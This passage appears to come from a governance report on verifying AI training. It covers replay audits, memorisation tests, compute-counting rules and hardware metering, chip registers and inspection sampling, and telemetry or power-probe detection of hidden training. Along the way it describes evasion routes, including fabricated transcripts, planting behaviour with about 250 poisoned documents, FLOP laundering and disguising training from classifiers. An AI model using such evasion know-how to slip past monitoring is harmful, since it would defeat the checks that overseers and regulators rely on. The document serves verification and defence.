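Replaying a large part of a run is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that a checkpoint came from the declared data. They found that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on text the model never saw − loss on d.

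If the transcript is true, memorisation of each batch jumps at the checkpoint right after it. If the developer made up the checkpoints or trained on the data in a different order, the jumps appear in the wrong places or not at all. The test also gives an upper estimate of how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It worked on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of open language models, and the pattern became clearer as the models grew. Choi and colleagues say that checking a transcript can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used in training, though strong assurance sometimes also needs some replay.

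The test is much better at detecting missing data than extra data, because a model trained on everything declared plus some undeclared documents has still memorized the declared ones. Liu and Sharma found that the method could not reliably detect additions. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. A few may be enough to plant a behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with about 250 documents.

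Shavit suggests that verifiers could also keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, which may deter a covert prover. But the test has to run on the developer's data, and a careful developer will want to read the test program first to check for leaks, so a secret test may surprise each developer only once. The verifier can still run new tests on old transcripts, because the developer can't change a transcript after handing over its hashes. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an unsolved research problem.

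### Training data that doesn't exist yet

Shavit notes that it isn't obvious how to extend advance commitment to reinforcement learning. Pretraining text exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes answers during the run, and their scores determine the next change to the weights. The training data therefore depends on weights that don't exist yet, so a developer can't hash it before the run.

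The developer can commit to everything else, including the questions, the scoring program, the settings and the random seeds. If the model always produced the same answer from the same weights, question and seed, these inputs would determine all the later data, and committing to them would be nearly as good as committing to the data. Text generation on GPUs normally varies from run to run, for the same reasons that training does, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that researchers have made it exactly repeatable. An early version reduced throughput by about 61.5% and a later one by about 34%, and the later version's developers extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to keep the output the same however many GPUs share the model.

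This would not cover runs in which the model searches the web, uses outside software or receives scores from people, because those responses won't be the same a second time. The developer could instead hash each batch of answers and scores before using it to update the weights. The verifier could then replay the updates, but it would still need to know where the answers came from. It could use the recorded weights to calculate how likely the model was to write each answer. This would expose text from a very different model, but it would probably miss a developer who generated many answers and kept the ones it preferred, even though that selection affects what the model learns.

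### What a sample of steps can catch

The formula for a TEE's random checks on an untrusted GPU also applies to replay. If the verifier replays each step with probability p, and k steps are false, it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, as long as replay always detects a false step.

| False steps | Replay 0.1% of steps | Replay 1% | Replay 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
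| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% | More than 99.9% |

If a checker replays a fixed percentage of steps chosen at random, the chance of finding a false one depends on the number of false steps, not on their share of the run. In a run of a million steps, 500 false ones make up only 0.05%, but replaying 1% of the steps would almost certainly find at least one. A single false step would escape 99 times out of 100. Replaying later steps would not reveal it, because each of them is calculated correctly from the altered weights.

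Liu and Sharma found that replaying 1% of updates catches effective poisoning, but they spread the changes evenly over the run. If 250 poisoned documents each fall into a different step, replaying 1% of steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. A large training step can process thousands of documents, so all 250 could fit into a single step. If the poisoning still worked that way, the chance of catching it would be 1%.

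The developer must not be able to predict which steps will be checked. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking companies that fine-tune models for others. The company first seals all its records with a hash, and the system then takes its random numbers from a public source that publishes them only after the seal. Liu and Sharma's proof adds a rule that each run gets only one attempt and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Otherwise a developer could repeat the training until the random draw missed the false steps.

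Storage also limits what the verifier can sample, because replaying a step means starting from the last saved checkpoint and working forward. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour for 100 days, there are 2,400 stretches between checkpoints, and a 1% sample covers 24 of them. At ten seconds a step, each stretch contains 360 steps, so 500 false steps could fit into two neighbouring stretches. The chance of catching them would then be about 2%, compared with 99.3% if the verifier sampled 1% of steps individually.

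A verifier could sample more heavily from suspicious steps, as ReplayAudit does when the recorded loss or the size of the update looks unusual. In one set of tests, the suspicious group included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate (the setting for the size of each adjustment) but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. When the suspicious group contained the cheating, the audit took 49% or 67% less time than a purely random one with the same chance of success. When it didn't, the audit took 38% more time. These figures also come from calculations in which Xia and colleagues knew where the cheating was, which a real verifier would not know. ReplayAudit always draws part of its sample at random from all the records, which avoids the weakness that Fang and colleagues found in the original scheme.

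### Three systems from 2026

The newer systems combine replay with cheaper evidence from every step. The table sets them beside ReplayAudit.

| System | What the verifier checks | Largest test | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | A fingerprint of every update, plus replay of 1% | Language model with 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | The developer can't copy or alter the checking software |
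| OVIG | The gradients from replayed stretches | Fine-tuning of language and image models | 14.3% more computation | Most of the checkers are honest |
| SciCheck | Statistics from every step, plus a few replayed stretches | Networks with up to 500,000 weights | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of one training run | The checker follows the procedure |
| ReplayAudit | Exact results and recorded measurements | Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights | Depends on the sample | The checker may see the data and weights |

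Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, replays a chosen update almost immediately, while the data it needs is still in memory, so it can check single steps without storing many checkpoints. It fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. A developer who swapped the weights between two steps would change the fingerprint unless the weights differed only in directions the fingerprint doesn't capture, and a proof shows that any such difference must affect many weights at once.

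The proof offers almost no assurance against small, precise edits. The 1% rate applies to ordinary training on undeclared data, which changes nearly all the weights. But when the system replays an update, it compares only one randomly chosen part of the weights exactly. If a hidden change affects 1,000 weights out of 2 billion and the system compares a single weight, the chance of hitting a changed one is one in two million. The experimental results are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the system detected every altered version. Others may still find better attacks.

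Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, also address how much difference a checker should tolerate. They compare gradients instead of weights, because later stages of the update, such as capping large gradients, can shrink the traces of cheating. They look at the whole spread of differences because a single total can hide a large change in a few weights. To set the limit, they repeated honest training on ten GPUs, measured how much the gradients differed, and chose a value just beyond those differences. The limit can be tight, since honest differences are usually largest early in training.

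OVIG replays stretches of up to 2,000 steps and stores data only at their ends, which reduced storage 1,996-fold compared with storing every step. It detected all the ordinary cheating that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipping part of a batch or calculating with fewer digits. They also tested an attacker who knew the limit and stayed within it while trying to change particular answers. This attacker never succeeded against OVIG but succeeded at least once against each of three older methods, including Proof-of-Learning and the memorisation test.

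These tests cover cheating that shows up in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored values. When they reused one limit with other datasets and GPUs, it wrongly rejected honest work 0.055% of the time on average and 1.1% at worst. If the average applies to each check, 10,000 checks would produce five or six false alarms, so a treaty would need a procedure for rechecking failures before accusing anyone.

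SciCheck, which works on much smaller networks, compares a submitted run's gradient statistics with the pattern of honest gradients learned from a reference model. The verifying scientist has to train that model, which accounts for most of the overhead in the table. In 2,700 runs on three kinds of network, the full system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs. Strong tampering with the gradients showed up in the statistics, but only replay caught a fabricated run that reused genuine statistics, which looked as normal as an honest run to every statistical detector in the study. Since a frontier developer would never pay for a second full run, only the replay half of SciCheck is likely to be useful at that scale.

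### What a hardware root of trust would change

The checking software in Training Witnesses can replay steps immediately because it runs on the developer's own machine, but it also has to hold secret keys there. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot get past the scrambling of the software's code, and they describe their protection of its Python parts as a best effort.

Scrambling the checker's code may be enough for Liu and Sharma's main purpose, a public leaderboard for researchers. But a frontier lab or a government could put a team of engineers on the problem for months, and they would have the complete scrambled code to study. Liu and Sharma's proofs instead assume a checker that produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly, which would be slower.

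If the checker ran inside a TEE, the chip would keep the keys out of the developer's reach, and its signed report would show the verifier which checker had run. The verifier would then have to trust the chip's design and its factory key instead of the scrambling. A checker that replays 1% of the steps would still miss a single false step 99% of the time, and it would not detect harmful content in the declared data.

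Replay would also remain useful if the whole training program ran on attested hardware, because a forger would have to defeat both checks. Someone who had stolen a chip's key could sign a false record, but the signature would not make a false step replay correctly. Replay shows only that a calculation is right, and the signature can add which chips performed it and when.

### Proofs without a replay

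Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for replay. The verifier can check one quickly, without its own cluster and without seeing any of the data. Xia and colleagues explain in their survey of the overhead that researchers can combine the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run.

The difficulty lies in producing the proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, calls training substantially harder to prove than inference, because it takes longer, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. If proving a step took 5,000 times as much compute as performing it, the low end of the slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured, proving even 1% of a run's steps would take 50 times as much compute as the run. A developer willing to use 10% more compute could prove one step in 50,000, or 20 steps of a run with a million. If 1% of the steps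 were false, the 20 would have only an 18% chance of including one. With the same extra compute, replay on similar chips could cover 100,000 steps.

Proofs that need less computation usually prove less. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows that weights with a given hash reach a claimed score on text that the auditor chooses. The computation needed does not grow with the number of training steps, because the proof doesn't cover them. This kind of proof can support a claim about what the model can do, but a model trained on forbidden data could pass just as easily. Another proposal, ZkAudit, proves the training itself, and auditors can later ask for proofs about any property of the data or the model. But Liu and Sharma say that methods that prove every step are usually too slow to be practical. They quote less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. Frontier models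 may have 100,000 times as many, and if the time grew in proportion, an update that took one second would take more than a day.

### Replaying a run without revealing it

Most replay methods assume that the verifier can see the data and the weights. Open-1B gives verifiers the most access, because its developers published everything and invited many auditors to replay a few steps each. Companies and states would not allow that for frontier or military models.

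Shavit proposes doing the replay on the trusted cluster where the developer loads its transcript, and cutting that cluster off from the outside world. The cluster reports only whether the files match their hashes and whether the replay succeeded. The verifier can then have the cluster check whether the run followed the rules, for example by measuring the finished model's performance on agreed tests.

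The cluster used for the replay would be small compared with the one that trained the model. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100-years at full speed, so replaying 1% of it would take 32 H100-years, or one month on 384 chips. But memory limits how small the cluster can be. A model with a trillion weights needs about 10 TB for its weights and running averages, which would fill the memory of 125 H100s before the calculation began.

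Both sides must trust that nobody has tampered with the cluster, and Baker and colleagues say that how to build clusters the two sides can secure together is still an open task. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this kind of partial replay was one to five years away. The cluster also has to reproduce the developer's results closely enough for a fair comparison. Shavit warns that keeping it compatible with the developer's hardware could be quite challenging, since frontier developers change their chips every few years and some design their own. Software like Open-1B's would help because it produces bit-for-bit identical results on different chips, but the developer would have to use it for the original run.

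To avoid this, Shavit suggests that the verifier question the developer about its record instead of repeating the training. For instance, the verifier could ask for extra checkpoints between two that the developer had already saved. A developer with a true transcript could recalculate them in its own data centre, while a forger might be unable to give a consistent answer. The neutral cluster would only have to check the answers in private, so it would not need the equipment for large-scale training. Nobody has yet worked out which questions a forger could not answer.

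## How can the compute spent on a model be counted?

Several laws require knowing only how much computation went into a model, and in principle a verifier can determine this without replaying any of the training. The verifier needs a count of operations it can trust and a rule for which operations belong to which model.

### Which thresholds are in force

According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*, legislators favour compute as a measure because it is easy to count and hard to fake. In practice, regulators leave the counting to developers, who report the result. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the figure.

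| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Applied from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate text, images or video | In use alongside the Act |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
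| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

A developer whose model crosses the EU's upper compute threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification includes the developer's own estimate of the compute and the method behind it. The developer can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

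The developer supplies the compute figure, so the developer also largely decides whether the law applies. If Kaplan is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and the evidence for this is Anthropic's own count. Anthropic does not seem to be using the figure to escape regulation, though. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June and expected the change to affect it more than most developers (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

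Others want a higher threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models would soon pass the threshold set in 2023. But if the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, raising the threshold would exempt some models the law was written to cover.

### What counts as an operation

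A developer can estimate its total from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

Suppose 5,000 H100s train a model for 60 days. At 35% of peak speed, they perform about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 40%, they perform 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it. A verifier who knows exactly how many chips ran and for how long would still have to find out what percentage of peak speed they reached.

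The other estimate uses the model's structure. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word). A model with 100 billion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two estimates can disagree even if the developer is honest, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues call the smaller figure, which counts each distinct operation once, model FLOP, and the larger one hardware FLOP. With that much recalculation, the 9.6 × 10^24 model above would be under the EU's threshold in model FLOP and well over it in hardware FLOP. One of the options Baker and colleagues give is to estimate hardware FLOP from sensors outside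 the chip and cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP.

The count also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a verifier who knows only the chip-hours can be wrong about the compute by a factor of two. A rule that sets a compute threshold therefore also needs to define how compute is counted. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers what developers should estimate and how.

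### Three ways to count on the chip

**Performance counters** already exist. The H100's counters track operations, instructions, memory traffic, power, and data moving over its links to the CPU and other GPUs. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter compute but also the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware's interfaces can reach them. NVIDIA turns them off in protected mode.

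The chip would have to sign such readings for them to serve as evidence, as it signs its attestation reports. O'Gara and colleagues propose this and list monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the useful components. Without such a counter, an operator could reset the count halfway through a run.

**Metering circuits** would give a chip a limited allowance of computation. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Each block controls some logic that the chip can't work without, and its allowance shrinks with every authorised calculation. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new signed licence. A regulator can therefore use the number of licences it has issued to work out the most that a chip can have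 computed.

This is only an upper limit. The operator might leave a chip idle to save up its allowance and use it later on a run nobody expected. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for licences that count processor cycles and suggest requiring reports of actual use.

An allowance also limits each chip separately, while the law applies to whole runs. Ten thousand H100s that each performed 10^22 operations, about four months' work at full speed, would together reach 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes caps of this kind, acknowledges that a developer could evade them by splitting a large run into smaller pieces.

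**The flexHEG tally** addresses this by sending the count along with the data. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock, which all data entering or leaving must pass through, can keep a running total of the work done by its accelerator. It could get this total from performance counters, the kernels it sees or power use, so the tally has the same weaknesses as its source. Using several sources would help, because a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently.

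| Method | What a reading means | Maturity | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Work done by one chip | On chips now, but without signed readings | Enough for a cooperative developer |
| Metering circuits | The most one chip can have done | No working prototype | Potentially high, but the circuits lie exposed across the chip |
| FlexHEG tally | Work that could have contributed to a result | A design on paper | Potentially high, but dependent on one processor and on the local count |

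Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. A firmware licensing scheme could reach existing chips within a year, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but it would be only as secure as the firmware. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher.

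### Adding up a run across many chips

Adding up every chip in a data centre can overstate the compute spent on one model, because the chips may be working on different models. The developer can report how it divided them, but its report may be false. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that attributes 80% of its computing to inference and 20% to training when the whole facility is working on one training run. A developer might also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones.

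Their tally instead counts all the work that could have influenced a piece of data. A single running total can't do this because it can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B with a note of the total. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. A adds those 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reports 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000.

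The error from double counting grows quickly in a real run, because chips exchange results at every step. If two chips start with equal totals and each adds the other's total to its own at every exchange, then after ten exchanges each chip's count is 512 times their true combined total, even if neither has done any more work.

The solution is for each chip to pass on a list with a separate total for every chip that has contributed:

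| Step | Chip A's list | Chip B's list | With a single counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | Empty | A reports 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B reports 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A reports 5,000 |

On a large cluster the procedure would be:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory.
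2. Each interlock creates a new session number for itself and sets its own total to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock puts the whole list in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips it hasn't seen before. For chips already on its list, it keeps the higher of the two totals.

Keeping the higher total works because a chip's count never falls during a session, so the higher one is always more recent. Each chip needs only the latest counts that could have affected the data it holds, not an up-to-date count for the whole cluster.

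Each entry contains a 16-byte session number, a 12-byte total and one bit that marks whether the source is a chip or outside data. Entries for a million sources take up about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. The extra data would matter more for small, frequent messages, but intermediate machines could summarise groups of chips. A run on 3,200 chips would need only about 90 KB.

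A chip may also keep calculating while it sends a long message, so the list at the front of the message would be slightly out of date by the end. The interlock can add a margin to the chip's total in advance and halt the message if the chip exceeds that higher total. The margin causes a small fixed error that doesn't build up, because the other chips keep the highest total they have seen and never add totals for the same chip.

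The method tends to overcount. If a chip spends a week serving customers and then joins a small experiment, the week's work is added to the experiment's total unless the operator restarts the chip first. The method can also undercount, because work that never leaves a chip isn't added to any other chip's list. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training. If a thousand chips search for good examples and only ten find any, the work of the other 990 is left out of the total.

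### Earlier work that arrives as data

Restarting a chip resets its total to zero, so a developer could save the weights to disk, restart the chip, and load the weights again as though they were new data. By repeating this, the developer could train a model indefinitely without showing a large total. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. Text written by another model, or gradients from a second cluster running in parallel, could also bring in compute that the total leaves out.

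The interlock cannot refuse all outside data, because training needs text and a deployed model needs its users' questions. Petrie and Aarne instead propose that it hash all incoming data and record the hash and the amount of data on the list. The developer would then have to account for the data in one of two ways.

An auditor inspects a dataset, perhaps by tracing the sources of random samples, and signs its hash to confirm that people wrote it. The verifier later checks that every hash on the list has such a signature. An auditor would easily recognise a file of weights, but text from a strong model can look like any other text, so the auditor has to trace where it came from. Data from an earlier monitored run is easier to handle because it can leave the cluster with a signed certificate containing the full list for that run. The next run can then merge that list with its own without counting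 any chip twice.

**Forced delay** requires the developer to show that the data existed some time before it entered the cluster, for example because its hash appears in the history of a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries nobody can change unnoticed. This doesn't reveal what the data is, but it makes laundering slow. If the chips halt at 10^26 FLOP and any outside data must be at least three months old, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs in a row. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take at least 30 months, and the nine waits between runs alone add up to 27.

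They think a delay of seconds might be enough against clusters that work in parallel. If two clusters exchange gradients after each of a million steps, a five-second delay per exchange adds 58 days. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that methods for training across distant sites are improving and need less communication. Exchanging results only once every 100 steps would reduce the added time to 14 hours.

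A delay of months would also rule out reinforcement learning with live web searches or human feedback. The proposal therefore lets small amounts of unexplained data through and keeps a running total so that they can't add up to a large amount. A safe limit is hard to choose because a small file can be valuable. For example, 40,000 customer conversations would take up at most about a quarter of a gigabyte, but if a much stronger model had written them, they could pass on some of what that model learned from 10^26 FLOP of training.

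### What a correct total leaves out

Even if every operation in the final run is counted correctly, much of a model's ability may come from work done outside that run. A record of the run's inputs would reveal some of this work.

| Where the ability came from | What a count of the final run misses | Would a record of inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a stronger model | The stronger model's training | Yes, if that model ran on monitored chips; otherwise it shows only text of unknown origin |
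| Fine-tuning an earlier model | The earlier model's training | Yes, because its weights are an input |
| Growing a smaller model | The smaller model's training | Yes, for the same reason |
| Discarded runs | All the experiments | No |
| A better algorithm | Nothing, because the total is right | No |

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that compute counts often leave out distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), synthetic data generation, and the training of reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's compute, so omitting the rest made little difference.

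EU guidelines count the compute of a larger model toward a smaller model distilled from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The flexHEG tally would do this automatically if the larger model ran on monitored chips, because that model's list would be attached to its outputs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls such a record a "receipt" and suggests that it could also carry hashes of the training data. But a developer who buys text from another company's model over the internet gets no receipt and may not know how much compute that model took.

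California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run. The EU is more lenient towards a company that modifies someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company could therefore use almost 10^25 FLOP, nearly the EU's whole threshold, to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider.

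Growing a model means adding layers to a small trained model, or widening its existing layers, and continuing to train. A developer that counts compute only from the enlargement onward omits the compute used to train the small model. The hash of the starting weights would be evidence of that earlier training, because under Shavit's seed rule the developer couldn't pass the weights off as random.

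Better algorithms are a different case because they involve no hidden compute. McCandlish says that they account for much of the recent gain in ability, and that a law relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models. Training after pretraining can also add a lot to a model's ability, even when its pretraining has barely improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. Including their reinforcement learning would make a compute total more informative, but the total still wouldn't measure what the models could do.

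Discarded runs leave the fewest traces. A developer may train hundreds of models to find the right settings and then use those settings in one efficient run. Only a short settings file passes from the experiments to the final model, and it looks the same whether the developer guessed the numbers or used 10^26 FLOP to find them. To see the experiments, a verifier would need records of everything the company's chips did. The company-wide log that Dean and Larsen propose would include failed experiments and unused reasoning examples, and would weight hours on different chips to make them comparable, but its entries would come from the company's own logging software.

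## How could anyone show that no other training took place?

An attestation report is evidence only about the chip that signed it. A developer with 100,000 accelerators could collect valid reports from 90,000 of them and train an undeclared model on the other 10,000. To check a claim that no other training took place, a verifier needs a list of the developer's chips that doesn't come from the developer, and evidence of what each chip was doing, including those the developer describes as idle or busy serving customers.

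### A register of chips

Few plants can make advanced accelerators, so counting the chips where they are made is practical. Shavit reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the level that efficient training requires. An international body could film the key machines in each plant, much as inspectors watch the production of nuclear fuel. It could also look for new plants by tracking the trade in lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

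Many more companies cut and package the finished silicon, so someone has to be answerable for each batch at every step. The last holder is responsible for any chips that go missing. Once a chip reaches its buyer, the register lists its serial number and its owner's name. Owners would report resales and losses, and investigators would look into large reported losses, such as thousands of chips burned in a fire.

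The register would miss some of the chips makers sold before it opened, but large data centres are easier to find than single chips. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that owners cannot hide the power consumption or size of a data centre big enough for frontier training, so grid records and satellite images reveal it. A verifier can compare the buildings it finds this way with the addresses that owners give for their chips.

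### Inspecting a sample

The verifier needs to pick only enough serial numbers at random from the register to include at least one chip from any large run. An inspector can travel to the chip, or the owner can remove the server's storage and ship the server to a neutral site, which keeps foreign inspectors out of the data centre. The inspector confirms that the serial number matches the one selected, reads the weight-snapshot hashes that the chip's firmware has logged, and looks for signs of tampering.

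Even the serial numbers are useful evidence. If an owner had secretly sold or moved 4,000 of its 100,000 chips, a request to see 62 chips, picked at random by serial number, would have a 92% chance of including at least one that the owner could no longer produce.

Shavit works out how many chips the verifier has to inspect. If q is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence of the forbidden run, the formula is

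s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T), where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | About 62 (the result) |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Computation in the run | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Computation one chip can do in a day | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, for an H100 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
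| C | Chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
| T_m | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1, or one every ten days |

H ÷ a is the size of the run in chip-days, here about 115,000. The run needs at least 3,800 chips to finish in 30 days, so a chip picked at random has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. A chip that took part has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from those 30 days. Multiplying these probabilities gives q, about 3.6%. The chance that s inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)^s, which falls to 10% at about 62 inspections.

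That is 62 chips a month, or roughly 760 a year, out of 100,000. Shavit's table gives 771, which is what you get with the usual approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q. The difference doesn't matter in practice.

A prover gains almost nothing by training more slowly on fewer chips. Stretched over 360 days, the same run would need only about 320 chips, so each inspection would be much less likely to find one of them. But the run would face twelve rounds of inspections instead of one, and the formula gives 63 chips to inspect each month.

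The number of inspections rises steeply as the run gets smaller. In the table, only the size of the run differs from the example.

| Run to catch | Size in H100-days | Chips to inspect every 30 days | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,160,000 | 5 | 61 |
| About 10^25 FLOP | 115,000 | 62 | 760 |
| The size of PaLM, a Google model from 2022 | 29,600 | 244 | 2,970 |
| The size of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 2,000 | 24,300 |

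To catch a training run the size of GPT-3's, inspectors would have to examine 2% of the prover's chips every month. Fine-tuning runs are far smaller, so catching them would require inspecting nearly all the chips.

The formula also gives the prover slightly more leeway than it appears to. A snapshot is incriminating only if the model had already passed H when the chip took it. A run that stops just past H leaves almost no such snapshots, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice H. To enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a verifier would have to set H at half that and inspect about 125 chips a month. However, the formula assumes every chip works at full speed, and real runs need more chips than that, which makes them easier to catch.

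Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to one run, especially if a government ordered them to. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as if they had one owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow in proportion to the stock of chips, and also as chips became faster or better algorithms reduced the training a dangerous model needs.

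### Chips that don't log

All these figures depend on the chips taking snapshots, which no chip on the market appears to do. Even if new chips did, Shavit expects that owners would need exemptions for scientific computing, teaching and small experiments.

Exemptions quickly use up the margin. If the owner of 100,000 H100s exempted a tenth of them, those 10,000 chips could complete the run in the example in less than 12 days. Shavit suggests limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they would be of little use for large runs, but leaves open how an inspector could confirm months later how the owner had connected them. The verifier could also press owners to put more of their chips under monitoring over time.

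A verifier therefore needs ways to detect training on chips that keep no record of it. Researchers published several in 2026, all of which look for physical effects of training. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, because the system also has to calculate the gradient. It then has to update the weights, which inference never does. A prover can spread this extra work out over time but cannot train without doing it.

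### Readings from the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic to the CPU. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine such readings, taken once a second. Collecting the readings doesn't slow the chip, and they don't directly reveal the data or the weights. The recordings came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and on servers with up to eight GPUs. They covered training, inference and other work such as scientific calculations and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

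Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to make training look like something else and retrained the classifier on the results. They ended with 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all the families but one and tested it on the one they had left out. It did best on training that used several GPUs at once, where it caught at least 99.6%, partly because an evader must also disguise the traffic between GPUs.

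The classifier did worst when the evader had studied it. With a copy of the fourth-round version, the evader escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining helped, but the classifier still caught only 43–87% of unseen attacks of this kind. A verifier would therefore have to guard its classifier closely and replace it if a copy leaked.

The larger weakness is that the readings reach the verifier through software that the prover controls. This is a serious problem if the chips' owner is the suspect, but not if a cloud company is monitoring its customers, because the company runs the machines. Rahman and Tajdari say that their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings from forgery, signs them on their way to the verifier, and attests the monitoring program. The classifier would then depend on the same root of trust as an attestation report, so it would not be a fully independent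 check.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid trusting the chip by measuring from outside it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 17 open language models during training and inference, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current, their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise because they produce a short dip in power.

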